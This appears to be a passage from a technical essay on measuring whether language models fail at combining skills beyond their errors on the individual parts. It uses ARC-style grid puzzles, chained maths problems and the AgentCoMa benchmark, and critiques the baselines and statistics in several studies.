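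With text grids and Python available, o3 got 24% of the grids wrong. Of those wrong answers, only 9% came with the intended rule, while 52% came with an unintended rule that fit the examples and 36% with a rule that didn't. The answer grids matched the stated rules in 98% of cases, so most of o3's failures on text came from inferring the wrong rule, not from misapplying it. With images, by contrast, o3 found the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced only 29% of the grids correctly. It often misjudged the size of the grid or the exact position of an object.

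A model can produce a correct grid without inferring the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people, though nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. An evaluator who counts such answers as evidence of a skill may then see the model fail another puzzle that uses the same operation in a slightly different setting.

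Even when each skill is marked separately, an early failure can hide a later one. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's written reasoning on 50 puzzles, presented as images, from Mini-ARC, a version of ARC with smaller grids. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Of 44 failures, 39 began with a misread image, 4 with a wrong rule and 1 with a rule applied incorrectly. When GPT-4o first described each image in words, reading failures fell to 24, but wrong rules rose to 9 and faulty applications to 4. Some puzzles first counted as reading failures therefore also contained a later difficulty.

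Current models can still know a rule and fail to carry it out when the task is long enough. *ICLWorld* (2026) tests agents that must follow a rule shown in a video while they use a computer or control a robot. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra picked the correct rule from a list 97.3% of the time on the computer tasks and 98.0% on the robot tasks. It then succeeded in 57.7% of the matching computer runs and 19.6% of the matching robot runs. Picking a rule from a list is easier than working it out unaided, and these tasks involve much more than one operation. Even so, a test of whether the model knew the rule would have poorly predicted whether it could act on it.

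### A standard for "has the skill"

A model has an atomic skill, as the term is used here, if it performs the operation with high accuracy across grid sizes, formats and parameter values, including on the inputs that arise inside composed tasks. If the composed task does not state its rule, as in ARC's puzzles, the model must also infer the operation from examples.

The first requirement is to test each rule more than once. Mondorf and colleagues gave models ten test inputs for every puzzle, whereas ARAOC has one. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. A single success is weak evidence that a model can apply a rule reliably. The sample also has to be large enough, because even a model that solves 100 out of 100 puzzles could have a true failure rate of about 3%, which matters more as a task gets longer.

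An average over parameter values can hide almost complete failure at some of them. GPT-4o averages 13% on Move, but its scores range from 1% for moving three steps diagonally to 26% for moving two steps up, and a composed task might need either move. Success at some values also may not extend to others. Deliège and colleagues trained a small network, not a language model, on grid rules with adjustable parameters. It could carry out new rules that lay between the ones it had learned, but not beyond them. A model may also have a skill in one format and lack it in another, so the single-operation test must at least use the same format as the composed one.

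The hardest requirement is that the model can perform an operation on inputs that arise in the middle of a composed task. The grids in ARAOC's Move puzzles have at most 16 rows and 16 columns and, in the printed examples, a single block. If a composed puzzle mirrors a grid and then moves a block, the mirrored grid can be 32 cells wide and contain two blocks. A grid produced by Scale can measure 25 by 25. A perfect score on ARAOC's Move puzzles would not show how well a model moves blocks in such grids. An evaluator can test execution on these grids by running the first operation with a program, giving the model the result, and stating the second operation in words. Inference is harder to test this way because a composed puzzle never shows the intermediate grid. If the evaluator reveals it, the model only has to solve two single-operation puzzles.

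GPT-4o falls well short of this standard on Move, Copy, Mirror and Scale. It also fails on Fill Internal because its score drops to 72% with coordinates. Change Color is the only remaining candidate, with 98% in one format and 99% in the other, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on grids that no other operation had changed first.

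## Telling a failure to combine from errors in the parts

The argument's third premise is that a model fails composed tasks more often than its errors on the parts can explain. To test this, an evaluator has to estimate how many failures those errors alone would cause.

### The independence baseline

Suppose a model solves a share *a* of the puzzles that need one operation and a share *b* of the puzzles that need another. If its errors are independent, getting the first operation right doesn't change its chance of getting the second right. Its expected accuracy on composed puzzles, which need both operations, is then the product *ab*. This is the independence baseline.

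Real errors may be related, but some limits hold however they are related. A model can't get both operations right more often than it gets the weaker one right, so the upper limit is the smaller of *a* and *b*. The lower limit comes from counting failures. The model fails at the first operation in a share 1 − *a* of the puzzles and at the second in a share 1 − *b*. These failures do the most damage when they never fall on the same puzzle, and that leaves *a* + *b* − 1 of the puzzles unspoiled. So:

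```
max(0, a + b − 1)  ≤  composed accuracy  ≤  min(a, b)
```

Both limits assume that the composed puzzle needs both operations and adds no other difficulty, and that the model performs each operation as reliably inside the puzzle as it does alone. A score below the lower limit therefore means that something besides the measured errors went wrong. A score above the upper limit suggests that the model found a way to skip an operation.

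| Accuracy on the two parts | Lower limit | Independence baseline | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 96% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% and 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 13% and 15% | 0% | 2% | 13% |

When a model is good at both parts, the limits on its composed score are close together, so the test can detect even a small shortfall. If the two accuracies add up to 100% or less, a model that combines the parts perfectly could still score zero on the composed task.

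Small errors add up over longer chains. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps correctly 82% of the time. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats this exponential decline as a law for an ideal reasoning model. A steep drop on long tasks is therefore evidence of trouble combining skills only if it is steeper than the per-step accuracy predicts.

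### How well the baseline fits real scores

Multiplying the success rates on the parts sometimes gives a good estimate of the success rate on the whole task. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models filled in a questionnaire about bias in clinical trials, in which ten questions depend on earlier answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro respected this dependence on 98.9% of individual questions. The predicted rate for respecting it on all ten was therefore 89.4%, and the actual rate was 89.0%. For Qwen3 32B, the predicted rate was 11.9% and the actual rate was 8.8%.

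Qwen3's result may be lower partly because the calculation used the average accuracy for all ten questions. If a model gets 90% on one question and 70% on another, squaring the average gives 64%, but the true product is 63%. The difference grows with more questions, so multiplying the accuracies of the actual parts is safer.

In other cases, multiplying the accuracies on the parts predicts a score that is far too low. In one test in *CodeWalk* (2026), a model works out how the running time of a chain of programs grows with input size. GPT-5.6-Sol was right 68.8% of the time for one program and 35.0% for ten, but the predicted score for ten is the tenth power of 68.8%, or about 2%. Its successes probably cluster on certain kinds of program, and a mistake about a fast program may not change the answer if a slower one dominates the total running time.

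In the same test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% with one program to 3.8% with two, against a baseline of 29%. Nearly all of its failures were timeouts, in which it used up its budget without giving an answer. Because it couldn't finish the longer task, its score doesn't show whether it could have combined the two results.

### Correct cells and correct grids

The same multiplication applies to the cells of a grid scored by exact match. If a model gets each cell right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get only about 37% of 100-cell grids fully correct, whether or not the puzzle requires combining skills.

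In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) trained a small network with 1.7 million parameters on puzzles from Hodel's generators, which produce new grids for ARC's 400 training tasks. They then fine-tuned it separately on each of 302 tasks, with 400 examples per task. On 210 of the 302 tasks, the network got more than 80% of cells correct but less than 10% of grids. Ingram and Merritt call this a "Compositional Gap" and interpret it as a failure of composition, in which the network had learned the local patterns but could not assemble them into a whole.

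Independent errors would create this gap on almost any grid. At 80% accuracy per cell, the expected grid accuracy is below 10% for any grid with 11 or more cells. On a 100-cell grid, it stays below 10% until cell accuracy reaches 97.7%. To check that the result doesn't depend on their exact thresholds, Ingram and Merritt raised the cell threshold to 85% and lowered the grid threshold to 5%, and they still found the gap in 56% of tasks. But independent errors at 85% cell accuracy would also meet this stricter definition on any grid with 19 or more cells.

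The paper's main example is a task in which the network got 99.33% of cells right but only 17.75% of whole grids. The paper treats this as proof that the network had learned the local rules but could not carry out the whole procedure. But if cell errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, the network would get about 18% of 16-by-16 grids entirely right, and that is a moderate size for ARC. Errors in single cells could therefore explain the result without any failure to combine.

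The results on some of their other tasks are harder to explain this way. In one, the network also got 99.33% of cells right but no complete grid. Independent errors would leave about half of all 100-cell grids correct, so unless the grids were very large, the errors must have been systematic. But this doesn't show that the network had learned the parts, because many ARC rules change only a few cells. If a rule changes three cells in a 20-by-20 grid, a network that copies the input unchanged gets 99.25% of cells right and every grid wrong, without performing the operation.

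Cells are also the wrong parts for this argument, because a cell is a position in the answer, whereas an atomic operation is a step towards it. Ingram and Merritt have better evidence that some kinds of task are hard for this type of network. It comes from another team's results for 400 specialised networks, with up to a million examples per task. Tasks that involve repeated steps or fitting objects into a space averaged 51.9%, compared with 77.7% for recolouring tasks. These results help show which operations are hard, but not whether combining them adds any difficulty.

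### ARAOC's test of Move and Copy

Wu and colleagues made 100 puzzles that combine Move and Copy. Two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, could hardly do either operation, so Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned versions of each on 3,000 Move puzzles, 3,000 Copy puzzles, or 1,500 of each kind. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved, with the independence baseline added.

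| Model | Move | Copy | Baseline for both | Actual score for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained on Move | 19 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mistral, trained on Copy | 11 | 32 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Mistral, trained on both | 25 | 32 | 8.0 | 4 |
| Llama 3, trained on Move | 21 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama 3, trained on Copy | 12 | 33 | 4.0 | 3 |
| Llama 3, trained on both | 26 | 27 | 7.0 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
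| GPT-4o | 13 | 15 | 1.95 | 2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to compose is limited, because all the models did badly on a simple combination of operations even after training had improved the single operations. This is correct as a description of performance, since no model solved more than 5% of the puzzles. They also base their conclusion on separate evidence about how fine-tuning affected scores on ARC itself.

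But this test doesn't show that the models failed more often than their weak parts would explain. GPT-4o's two successes match the baseline. Llama 3 trained on both operations solved 5 of 100 puzzles against a baseline of 7, and Mistral solved 4 against a baseline of 8. A model that combined the operations perfectly would still solve 5 or fewer about 29% of the time with Llama 3's baseline, and 4 or fewer about 9% of the time with Mistral's. The baselines are also uncertain by nearly two percentage points, because each atomic accuracy comes from only 100 puzzles.

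The eight rows together are some evidence of a real shortfall. The models solved 16 puzzles in total, while the baselines add up to 26. But the eight results are not independent, because all the models attempted the same 100 puzzles and six of them are versions of the same two models.

After training on both operations, Mistral produced a grid of the wrong size in 15 of the composed puzzles, compared with 6 of the Move puzzles and 6 of the Copy puzzles. Neither operation changes the size of the grid, so the composed puzzles may have disrupted something more basic than Mistral's ability to combine two rules.

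The results don't show that the models combine well, either. GPT-4o's limits run from 0% to 13%. Because Copy contains Move, its successes on the two operations may come largely from the same kinds of puzzle. If they overlapped completely, it should have solved 13 of the 100 composed puzzles, and a score of 2 would be a large shortfall. If they were independent and GPT-4o failed at half of the combinations it should manage, it would solve about one puzzle instead of two. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than a thousand puzzles. Even a complete inability to combine would be hard to detect, since a model that combined perfectly would still solve none of the 100 puzzles about one time in seven.

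Change Color and Fill Internal would have been a much better pair. In the puzzle below, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green, a blue ring turns red and its black inside turns green:

```
input    output
111      222
101      232
111      222
```

With GPT-4o's scores of 98% and 96%, the baseline is 94% and the limits are 94% and 96%. If GPT-4o failed at half of the combinations it should manage, it would score about 47%, and 100 puzzles would be more than enough to detect the drop. The same test could have worked for Llama 3, because it scored about as well on these two operations after training on all six.

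### Two rules from the same examples

Even when a model does well on each operation, the product of its accuracies is an imperfect standard if it has to infer both rules from the same examples. Three examples of a Move puzzle show the same movement three times, whereas three examples of a composed puzzle show only the joint result of two operations. Move and Copy each have 64 variants of distance and direction, so the model may have to distinguish up to 4,096 pairs. A model that can execute both operations perfectly could still fail to find the right pair, so the evaluator should also give it the composed puzzles with the rules stated.

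Shared steps can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model misreads half of all grids and makes no other mistakes. It scores 50% on each operation, and multiplying these scores gives a baseline of 25%. But the model reads each grid only once in a composed puzzle, and a misreading spoils both operations, so it solves 50% of the composed puzzles, twice the baseline.

Differences in difficulty also make successes on the two operations correlate. GPT-4o was about twice as accurate on small grids for both Move and Copy. Suppose half of the puzzles use easy grids, on which a model solves 25% of the Move puzzles and 30% of the Copy puzzles, and the other half use hard grids, on which it solves 1% of the Move puzzles and none of the Copy puzzles. Its averages are 13% and 15%, the same as GPT-4o's. If it combines the operations perfectly, it should solve 3.75% of the composed puzzles, almost twice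 the product of the averages. The evaluator can reduce this error by calculating a baseline for each grid size and averaging the results. ARAOC's puzzles vary in size, so GPT-4o's baseline of 1.95% is probably too low.

Some evaluators let a model try each task several times and count any success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this scoring puts accuracy on composed tasks below the product of the accuracies on the parts, even if the model combines perfectly. This happens because a composed task needs both parts to go right in the same attempt, while the separate tests can be passed on different attempts. If GPT-4o's 13% on Move puzzles and 15% on Copy puzzles were its chances on every attempt, then with ten attempts it would solve 75% of the Move puzzles and 80% of the Copy puzzles. The product is 60%, but it would solve only 18% of the composed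 puzzles. An evaluator can avoid this by multiplying accuracies from single attempts.

### Comparing results case by case

One way to avoid assuming independence is to compare results on the same cases, as the compositionality gap of Press and colleagues does:

```
       cases with both parts right but the whole wrong
gap =  -----------------------------------------------
                cases with both parts right
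```

If a model gets both parts right in 40 cases and the whole right in 30 of those, the gap is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The evaluator counts the 40 cases directly, so it doesn't matter whether successes on the two parts tend to coincide.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap depends on the kind of question, ranging from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. How often the model got all the parts right did not predict how often it got the whole right. Written reasoning reduced the gap from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

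Telling a failure to combine from errors in the parts would require matched sets of ARC-style puzzles, with a Move puzzle and a Copy puzzle on the same grid as each composed puzzle. GPT-4o failed 98 composed puzzles, but Wu and colleagues report only totals, so their table doesn't show how many of those failures involved operations it could do separately.

This measure is weak because one right answer can be partly luck. Suppose a model combines facts perfectly but recalls each fact correctly only 80% of the time, at random. When it has answered both parts correctly, it will recall both facts again on the combined question only 64% of the time. The resulting 36% gap comes entirely from errors in recall.

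Testing each task several times helps show whether a model can solve it reliably, but three attempts may not be enough. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to solve several tasks together, after solving each one separately in three out of three attempts. Accuracy dropped on every dataset except two that need little reasoning. The length limit did not cause the drop, since fewer than 1% of responses reached it in most datasets. But a model that solves a task 80% of the time will still solve it in all three attempts about half the time, so errors on individual tasks may explain some of the drop.

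### Chaining two school maths problems

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) also uses the product of the accuracies on the parts as its standard, in a setting that suits it better. Its test, Compositional GSM, joins two problems from the school maths benchmark GSM8K so that the answer to the first is a number used in the second. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands. The answer, 6, is the volume of Peter's locker in the second problem, which asks for the size of Timothy's locker.

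The two problems in a pair are otherwise unrelated, so errors on them are more plausibly independent than in ARAOC. Models also solve them well separately, and the problems state everything in words, so there is no hidden rule to infer. Hosseini and colleagues tested models on 1,200 first problems, 1,200 second problems with the correct number already filled in, and 1,200 chained pairs. They define the gap as composed accuracy minus the product of the two separate accuracies. The table shows how many percentage points each model fell short of that product.

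| Family | Larger model | Shortfall | Smaller model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1.1 | GPT-4o mini | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro | 5.8 | Flash | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 4.9 | 8B | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B | 18.0 | 9B | 37.3 |

With 1,200 problems, the standard error of a score is at most about 1.4 points. GPT-4o's shortfall could therefore be zero, but the smaller models' shortfalls are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini scored above 90% on the original GSM8K problems, so a test of the parts alone would have made it look almost as good as GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

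Hosseini and colleagues also looked for the cause of the shortfall and found that some models made more mistakes on the first problem, such as leaving out a step, just because the second problem was in the prompt. This distraction can happen even if a model has no trouble using one result to find another.

To test that ability more directly, they compared how well four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models solved the second problem alone, with an unrelated problem in the prompt, and after correctly solving a first problem whose answer they needed. The unrelated problem did little harm. The models did worse when they needed the first answer, even though they had just found it. This is much better evidence of trouble combining skills than ARAOC's Move and Copy test provides, because the extra text alone can't explain the drop.

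Accuracy on chained problems also depends on how the model writes its solution. When models wrote a program with a separate function for each problem, their composed accuracy was 149% higher than with ordinary written reasoning for Mistral 7B, but only 2% higher for Llama 3 70B. Training on single problems could also widen the gap between single and chained accuracy. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K, both accuracies improved at first, but between 100 and 400 training steps, single-problem accuracy kept rising while chained accuracy fell.

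### Requiring stable knowledge first

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the case-by-case measure. Its 390 questions require a model to compare the dates of historical events, for example by ranking the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing and two other events from earliest to latest. A question counts only if the model knows every fact it needs, giving the right answer however the researchers ask about it, and also answers every sub-question correctly when asked separately. The model's residual failure is the share of these questions that it still gets wrong.

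Requiring stable knowledge had a moderate effect. It removed between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed the sub-question gate and lowered the measured failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

Three models with seven or eight billion parameters recalled the facts about equally well, with stability scores of 88% to 90%. On questions with two facts, Qwen3 failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5 failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes failed 9 of 19. The difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 could be. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models were trained, though DeepHermes also started from a different base model.

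Qwen2.5's residual failure rose from 12% with two facts to 70% with four and 81% with eight. Some of this may come from a part that the gates don't check. Ranking eight events means sorting eight dates, and a model that knows every date but sorts them incorrectly counts as failing to combine. When the researchers supplied made-up facts in the prompt, Qwen2.5 still failed at least 28 of the 36 questions whose sub-questions it had answered correctly. That makes poor recall an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have had trouble with the operation it had to perform. A third gate could test that operation alone, for example by giving the model a list of dates to sort.

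Residual failure also depends on how much a model can write. The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3 could reason at length, it solved 23 of 32 questions it had failed before. Scoring errors also add to the measured failure rate. Another language model judged the answers, and in a check of 225 of them, which deliberately included extra doubtful cases, it rejected more than 40% of the answers that a person marked correct. Yu and colleagues therefore treat their failure rates as upper limits.

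The two gates are especially useful for comparing a model before and after training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on questions with two and four facts. The model's residual failure on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, while the stability of its knowledge changed by less than two points. This shows that the model got better at using facts it already knew, which a higher overall score alone could not have shown, because better knowledge of the facts could also have raised it.

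### A checklist for a valid test

To test whether a model fails for reasons beyond its errors on the parts, an evaluator should:

1. Choose parts that the model performs almost perfectly over repeated attempts, including any sorting or comparing that the whole requires.
2. Match the single and composed tasks in grid size, format, scoring, number of attempts and room for written reasoning.
3. Make sure that no single operation solves the composed task.
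4. Add a control that puts both parts in one prompt without making either depend on the other.
5. Where the model has to infer the rules, add a version that states them.
6. Count timeouts, wrong grid sizes and scoring errors separately.
7. Report the baseline, the limits and the sampling error next to the composed score, and use enough tasks to detect a gap of the size that matters.

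## Whether models combine skills they know or are shown

A better test of combining skills than ARAOC's Move and Copy puzzles would use operations that models can perform reliably, or at least show them every operation, so that only the combination is new. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, using ARC-style grids and giving examples of the individual operations in the prompt.

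### An unseen combination of three grid rules

Every grid in Compositional-ARC has ten rows and ten columns and contains one or two objects. A rule can change an object in five ways:

- move it one cell to the right or down
- turn it by 90 degrees around its top-left corner
- reflect it horizontally or vertically
- extend it into the neighbouring cells on the left or above
- recolour it red or orange

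An object's shape, its colour, and the presence of a particular second object determine which changes apply to it. In one set of rules, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip, and any object that shares its grid with a grey diagonal line grows upwards. A green L therefore moves down and flips, and if the grey line is in its grid, it also grows upwards.

In the main test, a model saw 12 examples, two for each single signal and two for each pair of signals. It then had to transform an object with all three signals, a combination that no example showed. In a comparison test, the model instead saw three examples with all three signals. The table gives the percentage of grids that were exactly correct.

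| Model | Three examples of the triple | Only singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.04 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3B, ARC specialist | 85.85 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 8B, ARC specialist | 95.71 | 0.70 |

The two specialists are language models that the winners of the 2024 ARC Prize had fine-tuned on ARC-style puzzles. With 8,546 test puzzles, chance can't explain drops this large. All five models almost always failed when they had to build the triple from its parts, including the two that were nearly always or mostly right after seeing the triple.

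However, a model could solve the puzzles in the comparison test without identifying a turn or an extension. A triple applies only to an object with a particular shape, colour and companion, so the same object appears in all three examples and in the test grid, and only its position varies. The model could copy the output shape from an example and work out where to put it. So o3-mini's 64% shows that it could read the grids and place an object correctly in most puzzles, but not that it could carry out each of the three changes.

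### Did the models fail to combine, or to infer the rules?

The prompt explained that an object's colour, its shape or the presence of another object could each trigger a change, that several changes could apply at once, and that the last grid required combining them further. The general-purpose models therefore didn't have to discover that signals combine. They still had to infer the rule linking each signal to its change from two examples of each.

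Their errors suggest that they often ignored the second object. Of o3-mini's wrong answers, 41% were exactly what a solver would get by following the shape rule, the colour rule or both, but not the second object's rule. Only 3% matched the result of following the second object's rule while leaving out at least one of the others. For Gemini, the figures were 25% and 9%. One reason may be that the examples for shape and colour together show the same object that appears in the test, so a model can copy that output and overlook the second object.

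The table below gives the main kinds of error as percentages of each model's wrong answers. A "wrong shape" matches neither the correct output nor any partial use of the rules.

| Model | Wrong shape | Only one change applied | Only two changes applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 11 | 22 |
| o3-mini | 49 | 31 | 13 |
| Mistral 8B, ARC specialist | 17 | 53 | 29 |

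GPT-4o's errors are harder to interpret. It could produce a wrong shape because it inferred the right turn but executed it badly, misread a rule, or combined the rules incorrectly. Nearly all the models' answers had the right colours, but neither of the two triples in this test involves recolouring, so a model only had to keep the colours unchanged.

The order of the changes adds another difficulty. Turning an object and then extending it can give a different result from extending it first, as this two-cell bar shows:

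```
input     turn, then extend left     extend left, then turn
0110      1100                       1000
0000      1100                       1000
0000      0000                       1000
```

A solver can work out which result is right only from the examples of pairs, not from those of single changes, and it must notice that the pairs also contain this information.

Mondorf and colleagues did not test the general-purpose models on single changes or pairs in the same setting, so the models' atomic accuracy is unknown. Low atomic accuracy alone could explain the results. If o3-mini inferred and executed each of the three rules correctly 17% of the time, independently, it would get about 0.5% of the triples right even if it had no trouble combining them. Asking for single changes and pairs after the same 12 examples, and separately testing the models with the three rules stated in words,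 would settle much of this. Compositional-ARC shows that these models could not go from examples of the parts to a new whole, but it is still unclear which step they failed at.

### Training that made the new combination possible

Test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in the test puzzles before it answers, raised the 8B specialist's score from 0.70% to 78.20% and the 3B specialist's from 0.87% to 73.70%. The training examples included single changes and pairs but no triples. There is again no separate score for the single changes, so the models may have become better at applying them, at combining them, or at both. In about 72% of its remaining errors, the 8B model applied two of the three changes, the most that its training examples had shown.

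A network with 5.7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the 8B model, did equally well, scoring 78.26%. Mondorf and colleagues trained it using meta-learning for compositionality, a method Lake and Baroni introduced in 2023 for made-up languages. The training data consist of nearly 83,000 episodes, each with its own rules. Yellow objects may move down in one episode and flip in the next, so the network can't succeed by memorising what yellow means. It has to infer the rules from each episode's examples and apply them to new grids.

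This is composed-task training, because the network was trained on triples. Five changes give ten possible triples, of which eight were used for training and two were held out for validation and testing. Every pair of changes in the two held-out triples also appeared together in some training triple. The result therefore shows transfer from some combinations to others, but provides little evidence about what a network could do after training on only the parts.

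Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment with four different choices of training and test triples, and then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the four splits |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.73% | 6.03 |
| No single changes among the examples | 75.27% | 12.95 |
| No practice in copying the examples' outputs | 69.05% | 9.23 |
| No pairs among the examples | 21.01% | 19.07 |

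The loss from removing single changes is small compared with the variation between splits, so it may not be real. Removing pairs caused a much larger loss. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that going straight from single changes to a triple is too large a step. The pairs also show how two changes interact, including the order in which they apply, and without them the examples don't determine some outputs. A network could still learn a fixed order from its training triples, so this ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

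Mondorf and colleagues also trained a similar network on one fixed set of rules. It got over 99% of its training grids right and none of 20 test grids with new triples. They conclude that ordinary training, one sample at a time, does not encourage this kind of generalisation. But the fixed-rule network had only 1,260 training grids, while the other network had ten test grids in each of its 83,000 episodes, so the amount and variety of data could also explain the difference.

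The network still scored 88.10% on modestly harder puzzles, which had moves of one or two cells in any direction, extensions on every side and four colours. These puzzles were still limited to ten-by-ten grids with one or two objects and the same five kinds of change. The result refutes the idea that networks of this type cannot learn to combine grid operations, but it doesn't show how far the skill would extend beyond these puzzles.

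### Mixing common sense and arithmetic

Problems in everyday language allow a stricter test, because models already do many of the parts well. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that need one common-sense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. In one, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and the electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. The question is how many items go in, and the answer is 5.

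Each question comes with two simpler versions. The common-sense version leaves out the numbers and asks which items belong in the cabinet. The arithmetic version names the drill, cords and leaf blower and asks how many there are. Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open-weight models on 180 such sets, with two worked examples in each prompt and written reasoning allowed. The median model scored above 85% on each part and 42% on the composed questions. These are some of the individual results, in percent:

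| Solver | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both parts right | Composed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 94.4 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Alazraki and colleagues define the composition gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both parts right minus its composed accuracy. The gap averaged 29 percentage points across 16 representative models. For all four models in the table, composed accuracy is also below the minimum share of cases with both parts right that their atomic accuracies imply. For Llama 3.3, that minimum is 90%, 17 points above its composed accuracy. The other three models fall short by 27 to 32 points. The measured atomic errors therefore cannot explain all the composed failures, which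 ARAOC's Move and Copy puzzles could not establish.

People showed no such drop. The 45 participants had no special expertise and could not use a calculator or the internet. Different people answered the parts and the whole of each question, so the 78.9% doesn't measure any one person's ability. But it is close enough to 82.8% to rule out a gap like the models'.

Alazraki and colleagues then tested the same 16 models on two older benchmarks that each use only one type of step. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, where both steps are factual, models got both parts right 53% of the time and the full question right 52% of the time. More than 80% of the failures on Bamboogle involved a part that the model also got wrong when asked it alone, whereas about three quarters of the failures on AgentCoMa came on questions where the model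 had solved both parts.

The benchmarks differ in more than the kinds of reasoning they combine, so comparing them doesn't show that models have trouble switching between kinds of reasoning. An AgentCoMa question includes items that the solver has to ignore, and it never directly asks for the common-sense choice. For example, "How many items go into the cabinet?" requires the solver to notice that some items don't belong there. MultiArith dates from 2015, so models have had much more opportunity to see similar problems in training. Alazraki and colleagues found the wording of the composed AgentCoMa questions less predictable to the models than that of the separate parts, and regard unfamiliarity as a likely cause. A fairer comparison would use unfamiliar questions with two steps of the same kind and some irrelevant items.

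To test the effect of irrelevant numbers, the researchers put the quantities back into the common-sense questions. Average accuracy across the 16 models fell from 88% to 81%. This drop is too small to explain the 29-point gap in general, although Llama 3.1 8B fell by 18 points. Reminding models to split the problem was evidently not enough either, since prompts that had them ask and answer their own follow-up questions reduced the average gap only to 27 points.

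The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that contributed most to the answers of composed questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic questions and by 3% with those for the common-sense questions. Alazraki and colleagues infer that the model failed to use its common-sense neurons. But a composed question has the same numerical answer as its arithmetic version, while the answer to its common-sense version is a list of items. The method identifies neurons that help produce the correct answer, so it would probably find more overlap with arithmetic even in a model that combined both skills perfectly.

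Models trained to reason at length had gaps as large as those of other models. Some of their scores may be too low, because they often write more than the limit of 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, before answering. OpenThinker2 32B scored only 62% and 71% on the two easy parts and 15% on the whole. The limit is less likely to explain the results of models that answer briefly, such as Llama 3.3. In a preliminary test of eight closed models from OpenAI and Google, some on only 60 questions, composed accuracy ranged from 28% to 72% and was always lower than accuracy on either part.

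### When examples of the parts mislead

Showing a model more examples of the parts might seem a simple way to help it combine them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that it often does the opposite. They invented symbols for simple operations on words and tested 12 open-weight models on nine combinations. In one, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the two words":

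```
* Dry Lie          →  Wet Stand
Sad Less #         →  Less Sad
* Eager Proud #    →  Humble Listless
```

The models could already give the opposites of common words but had to learn the meaning of the symbols from the prompt. Each prompt contained up to 30 examples of each single operation and up to 10 examples of the combination, all in random order, and ended with a new combined problem.

Adding examples of the combination improved accuracy, but adding examples of the single operations usually reduced it. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per single operation rose from 2 to 30. This seems to be because the models matched the problem to whichever kind of example was most common in the prompt and applied only that example's rule. As Liu and colleagues added examples of replacing words with their opposites, the models more often replaced the words without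 also swapping them.

The symbols mattered more than the words. Adding more single-operation examples had little effect when the combined examples and the final problem used a different symbol from them. When the symbols were shared, adding more single-operation examples affected accuracy even after the researchers changed what the combined examples did. The asterisk in a combined problem thus seems to have made the models rely on the single-operation examples with an asterisk, although the hash sign showed that there was more to do.

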